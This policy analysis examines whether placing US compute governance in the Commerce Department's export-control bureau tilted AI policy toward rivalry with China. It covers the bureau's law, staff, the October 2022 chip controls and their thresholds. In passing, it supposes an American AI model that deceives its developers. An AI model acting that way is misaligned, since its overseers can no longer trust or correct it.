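# Did putting compute governance in an export-control agency tilt US AI policy toward rivalry with China?

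## The export-control bureau and its role in AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, BIS has held most of the federal government's practical power over compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance is the use of rules on chips, data centres or training runs to oversee or limit AI development.

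Experts disagree about whether compute governance belonged in an export-control agency. Critics say the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pulled Washington towards a rivalry framing, which treats a foreign competitor's gains in AI capability as the problem. They say this left less room for a safety framing, which focuses on the harm advanced AI could cause no matter who builds it, including American companies. Defenders reply that no other agency had both the legal authority and the data to act.

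### Why compute is a point of control

Access to chips is easier to control than access to data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while the rest is information that people can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference and on other facts about the hardware. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. Computing power is also easy to measure and report. And a few companies dominate several steps of chip production, including design, fabrication and the manufacture of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

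The narrow supply chain matters most to an export agency, because a rule that binds a few sellers affects nearly every buyer. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources, and urges governments to keep the number small through export controls on chipmaking equipment. The aim is to leave inspectors fewer factories to watch under a possible future regime to restrain AI. People who worry about safety and people who worry about China can therefore want the same control, so the existence of a chip rule doesn't by itself show which group wrote it.

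It is uncertain how long this will hold. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, prefer to gather their chips in very large clusters, which satellites and power-grid monitoring can find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines newer algorithms that could spread a frontier-scale training run over scattered hardware. If those methods mature, they would probably hinder inspectors looking for large buildings more than an agency that counts chips at the point of sale, since developers would still have to get the chips somewhere. But the agency would also have trouble if developers could use large numbers of weaker chips that fall below its limits.

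### What BIS does

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reviewed the bureau in *Export Controls* (2025). The report gives BIS's mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives through an effective system of export control and treaty compliance, and "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Leadership is relative, since a country has it only if others are behind.

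BIS's everyday work is licensing. It keeps a list of controlled goods, sorted by technical characteristics. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and the computers built around them under 4A090. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted country or buyer applies for an export licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. Disagreements go through a dispute process, and BIS records the final decision.

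In practice BIS controls the file on each application. GAO found that the bureau processes applications in one system, sends them to the other departments through a second, and stores its reports on foreign buyers' reliability on a classified website that few officials outside the bureau can open. Some officials in those departments admitted that they had recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information there. Defense officials also cited seven licences where BIS had dropped conditions that an interagency committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply.

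BIS also oversees the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes to be involved in, or at significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS can still license sales to a listed company. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 such licences, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC, a chipmaker, and Huawei. The bureau put the number of new ones at 16 for the last three quarters of 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) recounts that the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained about the earlier practice in December 2023, finding that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even listed ones. That record complicates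 the picture of BIS as an agency bent on confronting China, since its critics in Congress thought it too willing to allow sales.

BIS carries out end-use checks to find out whether buyers keep their promises. Officials verify a foreign buyer before a shipment or look for the goods afterwards. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 after the goods had shipped.

Some of the bureau's work has little to do with exports. It investigates whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. Since fiscal 2022 it has also had an office that guards American communications and technology supply chains against foreign adversaries. And it surveys American industry under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies and demand information from them for national defence. In fiscal 2025 the bureau began surveys of the munitions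 supply chain and chemical suppliers. These surveys matter here because they let the bureau question companies that export nothing.

### The purposes of the Export Control Reform Act

BIS draws its main authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811) allows export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US national security. The second is to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations.

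These aims concern other countries. If an American company trains a dangerous model in Texas and runs it from Virginia, no other country's military potential grows and nothing leaves the United States. The foreign-policy clause is broad, and a president who made AI safety a diplomatic aim could probably base a control on it. But that control would still have to apply to an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. The Act does give BIS authority over some activities of Americans that involve no export. GAO describes these as support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military intelligence, so this authority also depends on a foreign danger.

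The economic clause instead favours selling. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) calls the balance between national security and export competitiveness a complex problem that has occupied Congress and the executive for decades. A legal mandate of this kind makes it easy for officials to argue about how much to sell to China, but gives them much less basis for addressing concerns about a laboratory in California.

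The Act can also cover foreign-made goods. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to items subject to US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The foreign direct product rule allows BIS to require a licence for an item made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

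### Budget, staff and expertise

BIS is small for its workload. GAO calculated that its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, to $191 million, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Of the 182 new posts, 104 went to the supply-chain office. Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and reviews licences, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although it had taken on the chip controls by then. Over roughly the same period, the number of licence applications BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943. GAO also found that BIS had made no bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016.

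BIS has since begun to receive more money, mainly for enforcement. Congress enacted a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended that request before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said enforcement resources are "spread too thin" and wanted to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

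The bureau's technical staff is even smaller. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), about 150 criminal investigators rely on 33 technical staff for licence determinations, which are expert findings on whether an item needed a licence. BIS asked for 19 more technical staff that year, naming engineers, chemists and biologists, and Kessler asked for 38 specialists for 2027. These staff assess goods and support prosecutions. Working out what an AI model can do, or how it might go wrong, takes different expertise, and the Commerce Department set up a separate body for it, the AI Safety Institute.

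The same budget document says one of the bureau's objectives is to control sensitive technologies, "particularly those destined for China and Chinese companies". Kessler's testimony had the words "AI Arms Race" in its title. Both texts clearly show the rivalry framing, but they date from the second Trump administration and defend a president's budget, so they are weak evidence of what the bureau would have wanted on its own. GAO attributed the 2022 and 2023 funding increases largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new supply-chain office.

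How well BIS now performs is disputed. It reported an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, which it called expeditious, and compared this with 60 days in 2024 and a legal benchmark of 90. Senator Elizabeth Warren compared it with 38 days in 2023. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she also wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. Warren opposes the administration, and the staff loss of roughly 20 percent that she cites is for the whole Commerce Department; she had no figure for BIS and asked for one. But the delays are hard to doubt. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports industry figures showing that licences to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025.

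### What BIS knows about chips and their buyers

Licensing gives BIS detailed records of proposed exports. A law of August 2025 requires it to report to Congress each year on applications to export to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to parties on certain restricted lists. According to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (2025), the report must give the applicant, the item and its estimated value, the end user's name and location, the decision, and the date, place and result of any end-use check. Probably few other agencies have a comparable record of who abroad wants advanced chips, and this is a good part of the case made by defenders of BIS's role.

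The record covers transactions, though, and contains little about how chips are used. It excludes chips that American companies buy and install in the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that even for exports, the controls depend on abilities they don't provide: verifying who uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power.

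BIS itself left Chinese companies free to rent chips in third countries that they could not have bought. It concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this gap only in November 2026, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS therefore does not always decide how to use its legal authority, which complicates any claim that it shaped American AI policy.

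The main events in the dispute, by date:

- 7 October 2022: BIS's first controls on AI chips for China
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI
- November 2023: launch of the US AI Safety Institute
- 14 May 2024: US–China talks on AI in Geneva
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule
- 13 May 2025: BIS's announcement of the rule's rescission
- June 2025: the AI Safety Institute's change of name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation
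- December 2025: President Trump's approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China
- 2025–2026: proposals to place oversight of frontier AI outside BIS
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to AI chips

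## The arguments for and against the claim

An agency can tilt a policy in at least three ways. The law it works under may prevent it from addressing some problems. Its staff and partner departments may favour problems they already know how to handle and have routines for. Other countries may see its involvement as a sign that the policy is hostile to them. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

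This report pieces together the case against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from separate sources. Part of it comes from general theories of government, most of them decades older than AI policy. The rest comes from recent critics of an "AI race", who mostly blame companies, politicians and White House advisers and mention export controls in passing.

### How an agency's law limits its options

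The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a government consists of many organisations, each acting mostly on procedures it had before the problem arose. Leaders choose from what those organisations can already do. For example, Allison argued that the Russian tsar in 1914 could order only full mobilisation or none, because his army couldn't carry out anything in between. Allison was objecting to the way foreign-policy analysts have often explained a government's actions, which is to ask what goal a rational nation would have had in taking them.

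Allison wrote mainly about routines and equipment, and mentioned statutory authority as one constraint among several. But a statute can narrow a leader's options in the same way. Because the Export Control Reform Act concerns other countries, if the White House asks BIS what to do about a dangerous American model, BIS will mostly offer ideas about exports.

That list leaves out some options. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes how a government could use control over compute to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and stop those who break the rules. An export agency could fairly naturally run some of the schemes the paper considers, such as an international registry of AI chips. But it would struggle to enforce a rule that several parties must agree before any risky training run starts, because a run in an American data centre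 involves no export.

This mechanism is the best supported of the three because anyone can check it against the statute, but it isn't enough to establish the critics' claim. Limits on BIS constrain US policy only if no other body is assigned the work BIS can't do. The Act also doesn't determine whether policy tilts toward rivalry, since officials can use it to refuse a chip sale to China or to approve it.

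### Staff, partner departments and routines

Allison also explained why organisations keep seeing the same problems. People who handle a narrow set of issues receive information about those issues, hire colleagues who know them and are promoted for dealing with them. Interest groups, congressional committees and counterpart ministries abroad reinforce this focus. His example was the US Air Force, whose officers rose by serving its mission, trained and worked with other flyers, and read reports about enemy aircraft. This made the Air Force's continual search for new manned bombers predictable.

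The same list for BIS would include licence applications as its source of information, the departments that review them as its partners, and exporters as its regular clients. Neither the departments nor the exporters have much reason to tell BIS about an American model that deceives its developers. But exporters want licences, while Defense officials have complained about BIS dropping conditions, so BIS's habits could lead it to favour sales as easily as confrontation.

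The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency's culture grows out of its critical tasks, the work its staff must get done. Official goals are often too broad and contradictory to guide that work. In a passage quoted by the reviewer davekasten, Wilson wrote that organisations develop a "distinctive way of viewing and reacting to the bureaucratic world". By this reasoning, a president who added AI safety to BIS's goals would change little as long as its staff still spent their days deciding whether an item may go to a buyer. In *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, Kettl (2012) draws a more practical lesson from Wilson, that administrators who are alert to an agency's narrow vision can keep that vision from undermining the mission.

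Extra staff may not be enough to change an agency's priorities. Allison recounts that General George Marshall asked army intelligence in March 1940 to set up a branch for evaluating information. The staff grew, but most of the new people went into the existing espionage programme, and at the end of 1941 the section was still working almost entirely against subversion. BIS has recently asked mostly for enforcement posts, which fits this pattern, but a bureau short of inspectors would ask for more of them regardless of its culture.

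In Allison's model of bureaucratic politics, individual officials bargain over policy, and each official's job influences how they see the issue. It also matters which department carries out the decision. By giving BIS responsibility for the chip rules, presidents may therefore also have given its officials and their partners a place in later arguments about AI. But Allison stressed that people bring their own convictions and obligations to a job, so a different under secretary could view the same issues differently.

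In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of each model and concluded that the models needed substantial reformulation. Allison himself called his propositions about organisations tendencies that hold "more or less". These propositions are a good reason to look for a tilt at BIS, but they can't show that there was one.

Guo and Zhang (2026) offer some evidence, though it concerns whole countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, they mapped which words appear near one another in official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They concluded that each government translates worries about AI into terms its institutions already use. The EU certifies products, the United States manages risks sector by sector, and China protects social stability. In the American texts, "risk" had the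 most connections, and "safety" appeared most distinctively with "robustness" and "reliability". No word for China, competition or exports reached the top five on any of their measures.

That result is evidence against the idea that rivalry took over American AI policy as a whole. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that different parts of the government define the problem differently. But much depends on which documents the researchers included, and their American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order.

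### What export controls signal abroad

Securitisation is the process by which leaders turn an ordinary political issue into a matter of survival that seems to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, they compared calling something a security issue to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words is itself an act. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver writes that a state official who uses the word "security" claims a special right to block a development by whatever means are necessary. The word also evokes a threat and a defence, with an important role for the state, and Wæver doubted that this always helps with problems such as environmental damage.

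AI safety can resemble the environmental case. A model may hurt people by behaving in ways its developers never intended, with no enemy involved. Officials whose job is to defend against foreign threats may look for an enemy anyway, or leave the problem to someone else.

Securitisation theory fits BIS only loosely. A securitising move fails if the audience rejects it, as E-International Relations notes, and some scholars prefer to study long negotiations between speakers and their audiences. That approach suits an export bureau better, since licensing is routine work with few dramatic speeches, but it still mainly explains how leaders win acceptance for exceptional measures. To explain China's reaction, critics also need the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step it considers defensive, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue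 in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor produces this spiral because each side takes the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent.

In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and the researcher Kristy Loke gave examples that involved BIS more directly. They wrote that the United States had complicated cooperation by putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on BIS's Entity List, and that American experts thought export controls had made joint work on AI governance harder. They also pointed to the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes, but that exclusion had nothing to do with export licensing.

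These examples don't separate the effect of the agency from the effect of the controls. Chinese companies would have lost access to the same chips if the Energy Department had issued the rule. The choice of agency would matter more for a measure with a safety purpose, such as a requirement to report large training runs. A foreign government might see that requirement as part of the chip controls because the same officials handle both.

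### The rhetoric of an AI race

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished an actual AI race from the rhetoric of one. They warned that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe the pursuit of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further and disputed that the race with China exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real race as one between mostly American companies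 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks.

China's public plans offer some support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the country's main AI strategy never mentions AGI, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop it. But public plans are limited evidence of a government's intentions, and the two works are not fully independent, since the Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

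Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI, for example, released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one four months later. But they allow for exceptions, including extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where leads have lasted for decades. US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment target this part of the industry, so the exception supports the case for those controls, though the rest of the argument weakens the case for racing.

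Rhetoric about an AI race can crowd out safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't fully match people's. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors, and opponents of a California safety bill made much the same argument in 2024. Zuckerberg spoke four years before BIS restricted AI chips, so the bureau can't have been the source of the idea.

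### The defence from necessity

Defenders of BIS's role could accept much of this. They could argue that in October 2022 no federal statute let an agency license, test or halt AI models on safety grounds, and Congress wasn't about to pass one. Compute was the part of AI development that a government could most easily control, and BIS already had industry data, enforcement staff and legal power over chips. On this view, if BIS hadn't governed compute, realistically no agency would have.

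*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whose lead authors include Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim, strongly supports the step about compute but does not defend BIS. It describes governments' existing measures as mostly geopolitical and cites them to show that compute governance is possible, without suggesting that they are wise or effective. It says the drawbacks of denying compute to particular countries or groups include worse geopolitical tensions, stronger incentives to make chips at home, and a concentration of power among those who keep their access.

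The judgement about Congress is harder to check, though later events support the defenders. In 2025, politicians and lobbyists debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and Arbel and Tokson quote leading senators from both parties on the need to stay ahead of China. But this is weak evidence of what Congress would have done two years earlier if the president had pressed for a safety law. A new statute may also have seemed less urgent once BIS had some power over AI, so the choice of agency could have contributed to the inaction that defenders use to justify it.

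BIS was clearly the agency to keep chips from China, but the case that it alone had the authority to oversee American developers is weaker. The Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers transactions with a foreign element during a declared emergency, both give their powers to the president, who can delegate them to several departments. BIS's experienced staff and records would have been harder to move than these powers, but they gave BIS the largest advantage on problems that were already foreign.

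Even if BIS was the only agency available, that answers only the charge that somebody chose badly. BIS could still have tilted the policy it received. To answer the causal claim, defenders would have to show that BIS would have followed a president who cared more about safety, or that the rivalry framing was in place before BIS became involved.

### Rivalry first, agency second

The causation may also have run the other way, with presidents and Congress choosing to compete with China and then using the agency that suited that choice. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) comes close to this view. According to the paper, American policymakers increasingly treated China as the central competitor in AI, concentrated on chips and supply chains, and made export controls a principal instrument of their strategy. Applying this account to BIS requires a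 further inference, that officials turned to the bureau because its powers matched a strategy they already had.

American fears of losing an AI race to China predate BIS's controls on AI chips. Transformer traces them to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS restricted AI chips the following year. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the key work on those controls to a few people with ties to the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. They included Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. If that is right, much of the policy originated outside BIS.

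However, the people involved may not have separated safety from rivalry. Matheny had researched existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, at Oxford University. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's strategy partly to concern about the arrival of AGI and a belief that whichever country got there first would gain irreversible dominance. Someone who thinks AGI is both close and dangerous might see withholding chips from China as a safety measure. The two framings would then overlap, and there may be no clear answer to which came first.

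Even if the rivalry began before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took on compute governance, the agency could still have helped sustain it. Allison observed that organisations often continue a programme after its costs outweigh its benefits, because they have a stake in it. If one president chose BIS for a contest with China, a later president might find the contest harder to leave because an experienced staff, a body of rules and several partner departments had come to depend on it.

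### Three tests

Three comparisons can help distinguish between these accounts of how Washington came to see the problem. Evidence of how China understood BIS's involvement, which is a separate question, has to come from what Chinese officials said and did.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If officials already described AI as a contest with China when they gave BIS the work, the agency didn't create that framing. The record from 2017 to 2021 suggests this was the case for the chip controls. Later assignments are a better test, especially any that started with safety as the stated aim. If their purpose shifted towards competition with China after BIS took charge, that would support the critics.

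Comparing BIS with another agency under the same president also helps, because a difference in framing may then come from the institution. But presidents choose which problems each agency gets. If a president sends questions about China to BIS and questions about model behaviour to a technical institute, the two will talk differently even if neither has influenced anything. The most useful cases are those where two agencies deal with the same risk, or where one takes over work from the other.

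A new president inherits the same agency. Allison's theory predicts that the agency will respond slowly to the change, because what an organisation does today is the best guide to what it will do tomorrow. He suspected that even President Kennedy couldn't get the US Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba in 1962. He inferred from the place where sailors first boarded a ship that their destroyer had stayed on the original line. If BIS kept to its course under a new president, that would be good evidence that its staff and routines mattered, while a quick change of course would be evidence that they didn't.

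A quick change in policy would not affect the argument about export law, however. Transformer describes the second Trump administration as keeping the language of a race while moving from containment to spreading American technology. Both policies concern what foreigners may buy, which is what officials decide under export law. BIS could faithfully carry out each president's policy on foreign sales and still have little to say about what American developers build at home.

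## The October 2022 chip controls

BIS published its first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Biden first gave the bureau work with a stated AI safety purpose a year later. The rule therefore shows how Washington described the problem before BIS had any safety work that rivalry with China could have displaced.

### Who wanted the rule

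In 2018, Congress asked the National Security Commission on AI for advice. The commission's 2021 report called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the military and AI companies, according to Transformer. At the commission's summit that July, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, adopted the European phrase "systemic rivalry" and said he wasn't sure the stakes could be higher (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, 2021).

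On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan addressed the Special Competitive Studies Project, which carried on the commission's advocacy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he described earlier policy on certain key technologies as a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted America to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This is about as pure a rivalry framing as an official is likely to use in a speech. The earlier policy let China buy better chips each year as long as American ones improved too, while the new one treated any Chinese gain as a loss.

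Sullivan listed AI among the computing technologies he thought most important, along with microelectronics and quantum systems. He said nothing about AI systems failing or escaping their developers' control. Russia's army was using chips from dishwashers after that year's Western restrictions, and he concluded from this that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The speech also covered chip subsidies, visas for scientists, the screening of foreign investment and technology agreements with allies. BIS ran almost none of these, so a framing that included them all probably didn't start in the bureau's licensing offices.

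Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the October measures as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, wrote that White House officials had discussed limits on chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration. This is fairly good evidence that the aim came from the White House, but it doesn't show who wrote the first draft, and BIS staff may have supplied many of the ideas.

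*Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) says that both parties in Congress cheered the controls, that Republicans wanted more, and that BIS "dutifully complied" with ever stricter rules until January 2025. Gregory Allen, who directed research on AI governance at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found "intense frustration" in both Congress and the White House at how slowly the government was adding Chinese companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. His example, in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, was Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that was not on the list even though some of its customers supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military. If BIS had been the source of the hard line, one would expect complaints that it was moving too fast.

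The bureau's leadership supported the controls. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, gave his reasons in a June 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said he wanted to sustain an American advantage in military AI, compared having the best chips to having better radar, and used a phrase from his long career as a defence official, "technological overmatch". He also saw the controls as continuing the work of the first Trump administration, which had tried to stop sales of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. Estevez was defending his own record more than three years later, but his answers suggest that staff can matter even if an agency has no strong culture of its own, because a president can fill the top job with someone who already thinks like a defence official.

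A rival account traces the rule to people worried about AI itself. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, had quietly pressed the White House for a harder policy because they feared advanced AI in authoritarian hands. Its *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said that the controls gave "every indication" of having been directed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works on catastrophic risks, funded the centre. Jacobin's evidence is that senior White House figures had belonged to the centre and written about using export rules to slow China's AI.

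That is good evidence that these officials already held the idea when they took office. It is weaker evidence that the centre directed them, particularly because the first Trump administration had begun moving in the same direction. Either way, the push came from above BIS.

### What the rule covered

Earlier US administrations had tried to allow chip sales to Chinese companies while keeping the chips from the Chinese military. Allen described how badly this had worked. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military research centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the banned chips for the military, and the university used them to build world-leading supercomputers. China's strategy of military-civil fusion also aims to give its armed forces the best commercial technology. CSIS concluded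 that Washington had given up trying to distinguish commercial from military buyers.

The October 2022 rule applied to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the bureau's control list. It set a "presumption of denial" for licences to send them to China, which in practice amounted to a ban. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the controls to foreign-made chips. Rasser and Wolf wrote that all such chips on the planet now fell under US controls.

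Other parts of the rule concerned China's ability to make its own chips. BIS restricted equipment and services for factories producing logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and for factories making the more advanced kinds of memory. Americans needed a licence even to repair machines already in such factories. The rule also covered items bound for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 quadrillion double-precision operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet or less. And it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

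The document also explains that officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company to that list by majority vote, but must agree unanimously to remove one. Restrictions are therefore easier to impose than to lift, which is one way an export agency could prolong a rivalry it didn't begin. A determined president could still tell every department to vote the same way.

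### The two-part chip threshold

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits, one for processing and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured processing by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the limit at 4,800. The limit for interconnect speed was 600 gigabytes per second.

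Nvidia's A100 was the most advanced AI chip on sale until the company released the H100 that October. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was:

624 × 8 = 4,992

With 16-bit numbers the A100 is half as fast, at 312 trillion operations per second, but its score is the same (312 × 16 = 4,992). The score includes the bit length because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by it puts both speeds on one scale. Allen gave the processing limit as 300 trillion operations per second, which is the same limit for 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800).

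The A100 exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent and exactly met the interconnect limit of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits with this chip in mind. Estevez later described the H200, which President Trump approved for sale to China in December 2025, as "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

BIS included the interconnect limit because developers train large models on many chips working together. The limit let BIS exempt powerful chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles. But the rule covered only chips that reached both the interconnect and processing limits, so a seller could avoid it by offering a chip that fell below either one. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's processing performance score of 4,992 but needed no licence because its interconnect speed was only 400 gigabytes per second.

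According to Allen, the administration intended to keep the limits constant while chips improved elsewhere, so that China would fall further behind each year. This turned Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" into technical limits. The test did not depend on what model a buyer meant to train, and an American company could install as many A100s in Texas as it could afford without telling BIS.

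### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the rule mainly by citing how the Chinese state uses computing. It wrote that China was using advanced systems to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It said supercomputers helped China design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to China's use of AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but gave it much less space than weapons.

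BIS explained its reasons for the controls in the rule's background section, which contains nothing about accidents, loss of control over AI systems, or dangers from American developers. The dangerous autonomous systems BIS described there are Chinese military systems that work as intended. It described Americans as people who might help a Chinese factory make advanced chips.

This silence is weak evidence of what officials privately believed, because the Export Control Reform Act gave the bureau's lawyers good reason to write about foreign military power and foreign policy, and little reason to write about anything else. The law's influence is clearest in the part of the rule about American engineers, which rests on the bureau's power over Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could help to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and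 that military-civil fusion made it hard to know which chips would be used this way. Rasser and Wolf explained that the government was in effect treating support for advanced chipmaking in China as support for weapons of mass destruction, and they doubted that allied governments would use their own laws in this way.

Sullivan and BIS gave different reasons for the same policy. In his speech, Sullivan said he wanted the largest possible lead in the technology, while BIS, in its rule, objected to particular uses of it, such as weapons design and surveillance. The controls matched Sullivan's aim, since they applied to a Chinese hospital as much as to a missile laboratory. Export law changed how the government publicly justified the policy, and if anything made that justification narrower than the White House's aim.

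BIS also declined to use a section of the Act that would have let the public comment on the new equipment controls before they took effect. Such comments could have brought in other concerns. BIS cited the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions" as its reason, and accepted comments afterwards, until 12 December.

### The October 2023 revision

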